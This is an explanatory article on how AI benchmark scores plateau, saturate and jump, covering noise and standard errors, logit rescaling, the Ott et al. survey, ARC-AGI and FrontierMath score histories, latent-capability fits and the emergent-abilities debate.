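# Patterns of progress in AI benchmark scores: saturation, discontinuities and changes of test

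## Score histories, and what counts as a plateau or a jump

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Its score history is the series of scores that successive models reached on it, in order of date. In many score histories, the best score barely moves for a while, climbs steeply, then levels off near the top, and people turn to a harder test. This pattern might reflect how AI systems gain ability, but it might also come from the way tests work. The two are hard to separate because test scores are most of the available evidence.

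### From one score to a history

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models (AI systems that read and write text), treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the task is answering grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is only evidence about that reasoning. However, most AI researchers report scores as if they were the ability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

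A score also depends on the harness, which is the software, tools and settings used to run the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 38 benchmarks, and the results it took from outside sources generally came from different setups for different models.

To build a score history, researchers collect and date results from developers' reports, papers and public rankings. Showing a plateau or a jump takes results from at least three dates, and many benchmarks don't have that many. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered 3,765 benchmarks for image and language tasks and found results from three or more dates for only 51% of them.

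Most graphs of AI progress show only the record series, which keeps the results that were better than all earlier ones. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) defines a record as an attempt that scores higher than every previous attempt, so a tie doesn't count, and the first attempt is automatically a record. The paper measures waiting times in attempts, so a long wait could be a month with many attempts or a decade with few.

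A record series never falls, and a line that carries the best score forward is flat between records, whatever other models score. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the record series as one of its standard ways to prepare data. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also repeats the analysis on three other versions: the main numbered releases of three large developers, the best score carried forward day by day, and a line interpolated between records. This was partly out of concern that more frequent releases alone can look like faster progress.

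### An invented series

Suppose a test has 400 questions with four options each, and twelve of the questions have a mistake in the answer key. A model that guesses at random gets about 25%. That is the floor. A model that knows everything still loses the twelve faulty questions, so the ceiling is 97%. Every six months a new model takes the test:

| Year | Scores in order (%) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
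| 0 to 1 | 25, 26, 25 | plateau at the floor |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 30, 34, 38 | steady rise |
| 3 to 4 | 37, 38, 36 | plateau (stagnation) |
| 4.5 | 68 | jump |
| 5 to 6 | 77, 86, 95 | faster rise (change of pace) |
| 6.5 to 7.5 | 96, 97, 96 | plateau (saturation) |

Eleven of the sixteen results are records. A plateau is any stretch with little or no improvement, whatever its cause, and this series has three.

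A jump is a single step much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts wrote for its study of sudden advances in the history of technology, measures the size of a jump in years. It takes the number of years of progress the new result represents at the earlier rate and subtracts the years that actually passed.

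In the invented series, the record rose from 26% in year 0.5 to 38% in year 2.5, or 6 points a year. The new model's 68% came two years later and beat that record by 30 points. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken five years, so the score is three years ahead of the trend. If the new model had scored 50%, the gain would have been 12 points, which is two years of progress in two years. That would not be a jump by this measure, although the graph would still have shown a flat line and then a vertical step.

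The answer also depends on where the earlier trend starts. From year 1.5 onwards the record rose by 8 points a year, and at that rate the 68% score is less than two years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts left such choices to its researchers' judgement, and called a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. It counted only discontinuities of more than ten years. That threshold may suit ship sizes, but it is too high for a test that is useful for only seven years.

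A change of pace is a lasting change in the rate of improvement, with or without a jump at its start. The invented scores show both a jump and a change of pace, since after the 68% they rise by 18 points a year, three times the old rate. If 71% and 74% had followed the 68%, the scores would have jumped and then returned to the old pace. A new pace without a jump would have appeared if the plateau at 38% had ended with 47%, 56% and 65%. Nobody can tell these cases apart on the day of the surprising result. AI Impacts assumed a faster trend only after two surprising points in a row.

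### How much of a difference is noise

Whether the models on a plateau really are level is a statistical question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the typical size of that accident, the standard error, is

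√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of questions solved and n is the number of questions. On a test of 43 problems, a model that solves half has a standard error of about 7.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's "true" score could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. With 400 questions the standard error at 50% is 2.5 points.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he accounted for this grouping. But two models that take the same test tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing them question by question reduces the standard error of the difference between their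 scores.

Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even on a test with a few thousand questions, a gap of 2 points is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations. Some record scores are therefore presumably due to luck.

The last two terms in the table can be defined using the standard error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. (The paper also turns the spread of the top five scores into a saturation index between 0 and 1.) On the invented test, two models near 38% would have to differ by almost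 7 points before a simple comparison could separate them, so the scores of 38, 37, 38 and 36 are indistinguishable. They are also far below the ceiling of 97%, so the benchmark had stagnated at that stage. The final scores of 95, 96, 97 and 96 are indistinguishable too, but they are close to the ceiling, so the benchmark is saturated.

A test's real ceiling is rarely known until somebody checks how many of its questions are faulty, and Akhtar and colleagues concede that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

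### Why a line goes flat

Ott and colleagues sort benchmark histories into continuous growth, growth that halts, and stagnation followed by a burst. They give three possible causes for a halt: AI systems stopped getting better at the task, researchers lost interest in the test, or scores reached the ceiling. Only the first concerns the systems' ability, but a plot of the best scores over time looks the same in all three cases.

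Loss of interest in a test is easy to overlook because it leaves no data. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among leading models whose developers report no score on either. Record scores on MMLU therefore level off partly because several models are already above 90%, which leaves little room for improvement, and partly because the strongest models are missing. Developers may also omit a test because of its cost or an unfavorable result, so a missing score does not prove saturation.

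The three causes apply to a halt after some initial growth, not to a flat stretch at the very beginning. A test can be so hard that models improve a great deal while still scoring near zero, just as they can improve without raising a score that is already near the maximum. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

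Neither lost interest nor a score ceiling explains the middle plateau of the invented series, because people kept testing models and scores had plenty of room to rise. Ability may have stood still, but Akhtar and colleagues list noise, a test too insensitive to register the gains, and flaws in the questions as other possible reasons for stagnation. They add that a stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

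### Stretching the scale

Percentages have another awkward property, which is that a point is not worth the same everywhere. Going from 50% to 51% is a small improvement. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. Researchers often convert scores to logits to deal with this. The logit is the natural logarithm of the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

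A model that scores 88% solves 88 problems for every 12 it fails, a ratio of about 7.3, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2. Scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% convert to about −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.

A model line that improves by exactly 2 logits a year would have those five percentages as its yearly scores, with yearly gains of 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. On an ordinary graph this looks like a slow start, a sudden rise and a levelling-off, although the underlying progress is steady. Real histories may not be this smooth underneath, but the shape of a percentage curve alone can't show whether they are.

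The logit treats 0% and 100% as the ends of the scale, which is wrong for a test with a guessing floor. For one set of programming tasks, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing score and divided by the distance from floor to ceiling before taking the logit. On the invented test, the same adjustment puts a score of 38% only 18% of the way from floor to ceiling, and the halfway point at 61%. The logit also magnifies noise near the ends of the scale. On a 43-problem test, going from two failed problems to one adds about 0.7 logits, as much as going from 50% to 67%.

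### The comparison with fossils

Long flat stretches and sudden steps remind many people of punctuated equilibrium, a theory of evolution that the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972. It makes two claims. Species change little for most of the time after they first appear in the fossil record. And the change that does happen comes mostly in pulses, when one lineage splits into two. (Statistical tests on hundreds of fossil series have given the first claim partial support.)

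Because a record series looks like a staircase, it is easy to describe in terms of punctuated equilibrium, the evolutionary theory that long periods of stasis are broken by short bursts of change. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) cites as evidence a finding about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. The best models gained about 8 points a year on it until around April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This is a change of pace rather than an end to stasis, since scores were already rising steadily. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) counts new model designs per year instead of scores, and finds peaks in 2017 and 2021. It calls the year-to-year variation (0.53 on its measure) consistent with punctuated equilibrium on the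 grounds that it falls between two episodes from the fossil record, at 0.79 and 2.19, but 0.53 is lower than both.

A more basic difficulty is that the second claim is about what happens when lineages split, and a score history contains only dates and numbers, not lineages. At best, it can provide evidence about the first claim.

### Three readings, and what they imply for forecasts

Researchers have interpreted the score histories in roughly three ways. Yin and Wang think that progress itself consists of long plateaus and rare, clustered jumps. Ho and colleagues think that latent ability (a model's position on a common scale, inferred from its scores on many tests) has risen roughly in a straight line, and that each test captures only part of the rise. Epoch AI finds a lasting change of pace on three of its four measures around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through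 a problem step by step before answering.

A forecaster has to assume one of these, at least implicitly. If ability rises smoothly, it makes sense to fit one line to the whole history on a common scale and extend it. If the pace changes now and then, data from before the latest change will mislead, so the forecast has to rely on the few points since then. If progress comes in jumps, a trend line may be accurate in most years but badly wrong in the year of a jump, when the forecast matters most.

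The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sudden large improvements in algorithms are rare, that past trends are a poor guide to when they will come, and that the evidence is thin. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps, and that abrupt jumps across many tasks would create risks harder to mitigate than those of smooth gains. Safety plans that assume AI will approach dangerous abilities gradually therefore depend on the first claim being right.

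## The case that progress comes in long plateaus and sudden jumps

On this view, the flat stretches and steep rises in score histories are real. Researchers spend years extending an existing method, but it makes little progress on some problems, however much data and computing power they add. Then somebody finds a method that works on those problems, and scores climb within months.

### Five years on one test

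The best example is probably ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-1, recounts the test's history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A 2020 competition drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Programs of that kind dominated for three more years. Meanwhile, developers raised language models' scores on other tests simply by training the models on more data with more computing power, but the models stayed weak on ARC-AGI-1.

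Scores rose sharply in 2024. Competition entrants began to train their models on each puzzle's examples during the test, and reached 53.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, gives 55.5% for that year's winner, the team MindsAI. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 also made progress at about the same time. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

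The foundation attributes the rise to reasoning models, which it says can adapt to a problem they have never met, while a language model without a reasoning stage can only recall and blend patterns from its training data. This explanation has some support, because as of March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without a reasoning stage. If the steady growth of models and training data had caused the rise, those models should have improved too. This comes close to a comparison with and without the new method, which most accounts of sudden progress lack.

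Part of the later climb may come from practice, though. The foundation believes the leading models have trained, by accident or on purpose, on very large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and its successor. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the test's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

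Using ARC-AGI-1 as an example also introduces selection bias, because the test was designed to defeat the shortcuts that existing systems relied on. Such a test is more likely than most to have a plateau, so it can show that real plateaus happen but not how common they are.

### What 3,765 benchmarks look like

Ott and colleagues carried out the founding survey of the shapes of score histories, using results from 2008 to mid-2021 in the public database Papers With Code. Many of their 3,765 benchmarks had too few dated results to show a shape, so they kept only series of record scores with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks, because each metric on a benchmark has its own series.

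They prepared each series in the same way. They gave it a value for every day by carrying the last record forward, rescaled the values so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, and then resampled all the series to a common length. A self-organising map, a kind of neural network that places similar curves near each other, then sorted the curves into three clusters:

| Cluster | Series | Share |
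|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

The pattern that the plateau view predicts is the least common of the three, and continuous growth is almost twice as common. A defender of the view could reply that the early-saturation series also made most of their gains in a short time, but at the start instead of the end. Counted that way, 57% of the series had a burst. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks is hard to predict and prone to unexpected bursts. They attributed this partly to real bursts in ability and partly to the limitations of benchmarking.

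The clusters are weaker evidence than the numbers suggest, mainly because of the rescaling. To compare steps on different benchmarks, Ott and colleagues define the relative improvement of each record as

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)/(M − A)

where Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ the one before it, A the first result in the series and M the last. If we add up all the steps in a series, the intermediate records cancel out and the sum is (M − A)/(M − A), which is 1. Every series therefore ends at 1, whether the total gain was 60 points or 3.

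Suppose that the records on one test are 20%, 22%, 24% and 80%, and on another 90.0%, 90.1%, 90.2% and 93.0%. The last step is 56 points on the first test and 2.8 on the second, but the relative improvements, measured as shares of the total gain, are 0.03, 0.03 and 0.93 on both. The 56-point step is a dramatic advance. But if the second test has 400 questions, two scores near 90% would have to differ by about 4 points for a simple comparison to distinguish them, so all the differences between its records might be noise.

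Ott and colleagues used this formula for their maps of progress across tasks, but rescaling each record series from 0 to 1 before clustering has the same effect. Giving every series the same length also removes its duration. A burst that took six months of a two-year history looks the same as one that took five years of a twenty-year history. The clusters therefore show the shapes of the curves, but not how much or how fast ability changed.

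Gradual progress can also look like a plateau followed by a jump if results from the middle of the climb are missing. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of 365 papers and estimated that the database held only about a third of all record-setting results.

Bursts may also depend on who is working on a test. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and found that persistent communities spanning several institutions were more likely to improve on the best score. A neglected test might therefore show a burst when such a community takes it up, even without a new discovery.

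### Eras and architectures

Two of the papers that compare AI with punctuated equilibrium rely on other kinds of data. Baciak and colleagues divide the history of AI into five eras, each ending with a disruptive event:

| Era | Event at its end |
|---|---|
| 1943–1956 | the Dartmouth Conference |
| 1956–1986 | the collapse of expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) |
| 1986–2012 | AlexNet, an image-recognition network |
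| 2012–2017 | the transformer, the network design behind today's language models |
| since 2017 | none so far |

This is a reasonable outline of the field's history, but it doesn't measure progress. The list mixes a conference, a commercial failure and two technical advances, and the procedure could not have shown that progress was smooth. The paper also starts a new epoch within the current era at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though it describes ChatGPT as mainly an innovation in deployment, not a technical advance. If so, there is no particular reason why benchmark scores should have jumped that month.

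Baciak and colleagues regard the shrinking gaps between turning points, from decades to about a year, as the defining sign of punctuated equilibrium. But the theory's claims are about stasis and about change when lineages split, and neither predicts shrinking gaps. People also tend to remember more turning points from recent years than from earlier decades, so a hand-picked list would probably show shrinking gaps anyway.

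The paper does offer a formal criterion. It takes the share p of total use that belongs to each AI system in each setting, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

H is zero if one system accounts for all use, and it grows as use spreads more evenly across systems. A punctuation occurs when H rises faster than a critical rate. Baciak and colleagues say that the launch of ChatGPT and the January 2025 release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 both far exceeded this rate. However, they give no value for H or the critical rate, and leave calibration to future work.

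The criterion would also miss a sudden takeover by one system. If two systems each have half of the use, H is 0.69. If one of them then takes 90%, H falls to 0.33, so the change doesn't count as a punctuation. Even with perfect data, H would measure how use is divided among systems, not how well they perform.

Spiro at least counts something, namely 125 named network architectures by the year in which they appeared, from 2012 to 2024. His figure of 0.53 for the variation between years is the coefficient of variation of these counts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A high value doesn't require bursts. Take these invented counts for thirteen years:

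1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 13, 16, 17, 15, 13, 11, 8, 6

They also add up to 125 and have a coefficient of variation of 0.53, but they rise and fall smoothly. The coefficient ignores the order of the years, so it can't distinguish a gentle hump from a series of bursts. Spiro also reports that a smooth S-shaped curve fits the cumulative number of architectures almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with long periods of stasis.

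Spiro also collected 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component of a model and measure the effect on performance. Of the 568 that removed a component completely, 68% made performance worse, 19% left it about the same and 13% improved it. A few removals had very large effects. If the benefits of new components are equally uneven, progress should consist of many small gains and a few big ones, which roughly matches the jump view.

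But an ablation measures how much worse a finished model performs without a component, and researchers may have designed the rest of the model around that component. The gain when they first added it could have been much smaller. Spiro also notes that deliberate changes to ordinary software have similarly uneven effects, so the unevenness may be common to anything built from modules. And the many small gains would still add up between the big ones, so uneven steps alone don't produce plateaus.

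### How often other technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020, shows that sudden jumps have happened in the history of technology, so there is precedent for expecting them in AI. AI Impacts measures a jump by the years of progress gained on the earlier trend. In its example, a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year, and a new development adds 200 units five years after the last measurement. That is worth 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

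AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one substantial discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had a large one, of at least 100 years. Ten events produced large discontinuities that the researchers also judged to be robust. Nuclear weapons, for instance, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

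These numbers can't serve as a base rate for AI. AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of developments that might have been discontinuous, and preferred measures that looked likely to contain a jump. It describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, large robust discontinuities made up only 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

In another respect the method is strict, because it doesn't count a burst as a discontinuity if the burst only makes up for earlier slow progress, as in the invented series. That rule makes sense for testing whether a technology can get far ahead of forecasts, but many people have such bursts in mind when they talk about plateaus and jumps.

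The results also depend on which curve the researchers extend. The tonnage of the largest British warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if they extend a straight line or an exponential, but none if they extend a hyperbola, which gets steeper faster than an exponential.

A jump in one measure can also come from steady progress in another. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about 350 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military load could cross the ocean. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count until one had the range to cross. Scores could jump in the same way on a benchmark that gives no credit until a model has several abilities.

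Only two of the case studies are about AI, and neither contains a discontinuity of more than ten years. One covers the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other covers AlexNet, which Baciak and colleagues treat as the end of an era. AlexNet sharply cut the error rate in image recognition in 2012, but by less than ten years' worth of progress at the rate of the competition's two previous years. This doesn't rule out a smaller jump of, say, three years. Two years is also a short baseline for judging what was normal.

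### The hardest recent tests

The most striking rises came after all of these studies. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, came out on 24 March 2025, and people take about five minutes per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The winners of that year's competition, who had limited computing power, reached 24%. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model at 37.6%, for $2.20 per puzzle. A system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54%, for $30 per puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

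This is fast progress, but it doesn't look much like a plateau followed by a jump. The three results from 2025 already fill much of the range, and they show how much scores vary with the system and the budget at a single time. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that the 90.4% only matched earlier top scores, so other models had got there first and the climb from 37.6% took less than eight months.

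AI systems went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, to solving nearly all of it in fourteen months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set with fewer problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores show that progress was quick, but not whether it was steady or came in a single jump.

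ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent case for a jump. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, rather than puzzles on a page. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has to find out by trial what the moves do and what the goal is, and then has to win a series of levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Ordinary people can solve all the games.

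When the test came out on 25 March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Newer models didn't help at first. In May, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, although both had improved on many other benchmarks. Then the record began to move:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
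| 25 March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The June score is from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and The Decoder reported the GPT-5.6 Sol score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the 62.7% score, which GPT-6 Astra achieved with the harness ARC Prize uses to compare all models. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that includes OpenAI's own memory features.

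OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. If that run used OpenAI's memory features, it improved on the previous model by a tenth of a point. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work where scores still had room to rise. OpenAI put the new model 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which looks like an ordinary step.

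### What survives the conversion to logits

A percentage curve bends near 0% and 100% even when the underlying progress is steady, but this doesn't explain the steep rise on ARC-AGI-3. In logits, the record went from −5.3 to 0.5 in little more than five months, or about 1.1 logits a month. The steadily improving model line in the earlier example gained 2 logits a year and would have needed almost three years for the same rise.

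The conversion does change the size of the jump. Between launch and 1 June the record rose by one percentage point, or 1.1 logits. At that pace, the gain between 1 June and 24 July would have taken more than five years measured in percentage points, but less than seven months measured in logits. It actually took under two months, which put the record about five years ahead of its earlier trend in percentage points and about five months ahead in logits. AI Impacts would not count either lead as a discontinuity, even though the score had grown twentyfold.

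The baseline is also poor because it consists of two scores close to zero, where a tiny difference in performance makes a large difference in logits. Logits are also meant for scores that measure the share of tasks solved, while an ARC-AGI-3 score also reflects how many actions the model used. The figures in logits are therefore rough, but only a very large error would make the rise look gradual.

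The rise looks more like a very steep climb over one summer, with contributions from two companies, than a single jump. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. On the common harness, though, the record rose about half as fast per day between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra as it had in the weeks before Opus 5. Part of the difference between those two models' scores may also come from the settings. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its "high" level of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" level and 62.7% at its maximum level, though the two companies' levels may not be equivalent.

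The series also lacks a long plateau. Scores stayed near zero for about ten weeks, and nobody knows how earlier models would have ranked on this test if it had existed in 2023. ARC-AGI-1 has the long flat stretch that this view requires, and ARC-AGI-3 has the better-documented rise, but none of these tests clearly shows both.

ARC Prize's observations of how the models play provide a plausible mechanism for sudden jumps. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even in games they solved. A model therefore earns little of a game's score while it understands the game only partly, and almost all of it once it understands the game fully.

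But this mechanism also allows ability to improve before the score does, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.8. ARC Prize noted that Opus 4.8 treated the games as systems of objects, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures. Opus 4.8 got through some early levels but then pursued a wrong goal, so it scored only 1.5% despite its better understanding. Claude Opus 5 went further and translated the games into algebra, and it scored twenty times as high. The second improvement may have been much larger than the first, or the two may have been similar in size and only the second was enough to win games.

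## The case that ability rises smoothly and the tests produce the jumps

A model can get better at a task for some time before its score moves, as Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have done on ARC-AGI-3. People who think ability rises smoothly explain most plateaus and jumps this way. In their view, AI systems improve at a fairly even pace, but any one test is sensitive to only a short stretch of that improvement. Scores stay flat before that stretch, climb quickly during it, and then go flat again.

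### A steady rise on one test

The argument assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and that it follows the logistic function, which reverses the logit:

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is ability minus difficulty. When the two are equal, x is 0 and the model scores 50%. Now extend the earlier example of a model line that gains 2 logits a year, and let it start 6 units below the test's difficulty:

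| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Score on a steeper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 | −4 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 100% |

The third column shows a plateau, a rapid rise and another plateau because σ rises at a rate of σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% but about 0.02 at 2%. The same small gain in ability therefore adds more than ten times as many points in the middle of the curve as near its ends.

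Even this steady series contains a jump by AI Impacts' measure. The score rose by about 5.8 points a year in the first two years, then by 38 points in the next year. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken six and a half years, so the score is five and a half years ahead of its trend.

In the last column, x is multiplied by 3 before it goes into the function. This describes a test whose questions are all about equally hard, so once models can solve one, they can soon solve nearly all of them. If the developer released models only in years 2 and 4, the score would go from 0.2% to 99.8% in a single step.

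### Thirty-eight tests on one scale

A single test can't show whether ability really was steady, because it is informative for only a few years. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated ability from many tests at once, using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, a single value that applies to every test. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α describes how closely the benchmark's tasks cluster in difficulty, and a high α produces a steep curve like the one in the last column above. Epoch AI compares the idea to chess ratings, which can put both players and puzzles on one scale.

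Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method relies on models having scores on several of the same benchmarks. They then fitted C, D and α to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

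The equation alone doesn't fix the scale, because doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every C and D. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The fit doesn't use the models' release dates. Yet when Ho and colleagues plotted capability against release date, the best models at any given time lay roughly along a straight line. The line rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and 0.55 units is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

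At this pace, a benchmark with a slope of 1 would take more than seven years to go from 12% to 88%, while one with a slope of 4 would take less than two. Steady growth in ability can therefore saturate a test quickly if the test's slope is steep.

The estimate changes little when some of the tests are removed. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis a hundred times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random, and got a median of 0.54 units a year. The estimate is more sensitive to the choice of period. The main analysis starts in 2023, and adding the few earlier models lowers the trend to 0.42, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one.

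Ho and colleagues also checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the line for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had chosen the least favourable date they could, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. That the error was still small supports the smooth view. But faster progress would also make the forecast too low, and the error grows if the forecast includes data from before 2023.

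The individual capability scores rise less evenly than the straight line suggests. The best score rose by 0.21 units in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.84 units in the next fourteen months, to GPT-5. Neither period was a plateau followed by a single jump, since several models lie in between.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about whether tests create the jumps that appear when scores are plotted against model size instead of date. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

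One of their examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the paper's appendix lists 137 emergent abilities.

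Scores on the Word in Context test show another misleading plateau. The test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training method was at fault. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, beat chance once it was scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

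In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that the abruptness comes from the researcher's choice of metric, and that a different metric applied to the same model outputs would show gradual improvement.

Exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, is the simplest case. Suppose a problem has ten steps, the model has to get all of them right, and a mistake in one step doesn't make mistakes in the others more likely. If p is the accuracy on each step, the chance of solving the problem is p¹⁰:

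| Accuracy per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% is a large improvement in the model but leaves the score near zero, while raising it from 90% to 99%, a smaller change in percentage points, increases the score by 55 points.

Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. A model might give the correct option a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong option 35%, and so get the question wrong. If those probabilities shift slightly, to 34% and 33%, it gets the question right. The score on a whole test will jump only if many questions cross the threshold at around the same time, as on the steeper test above.

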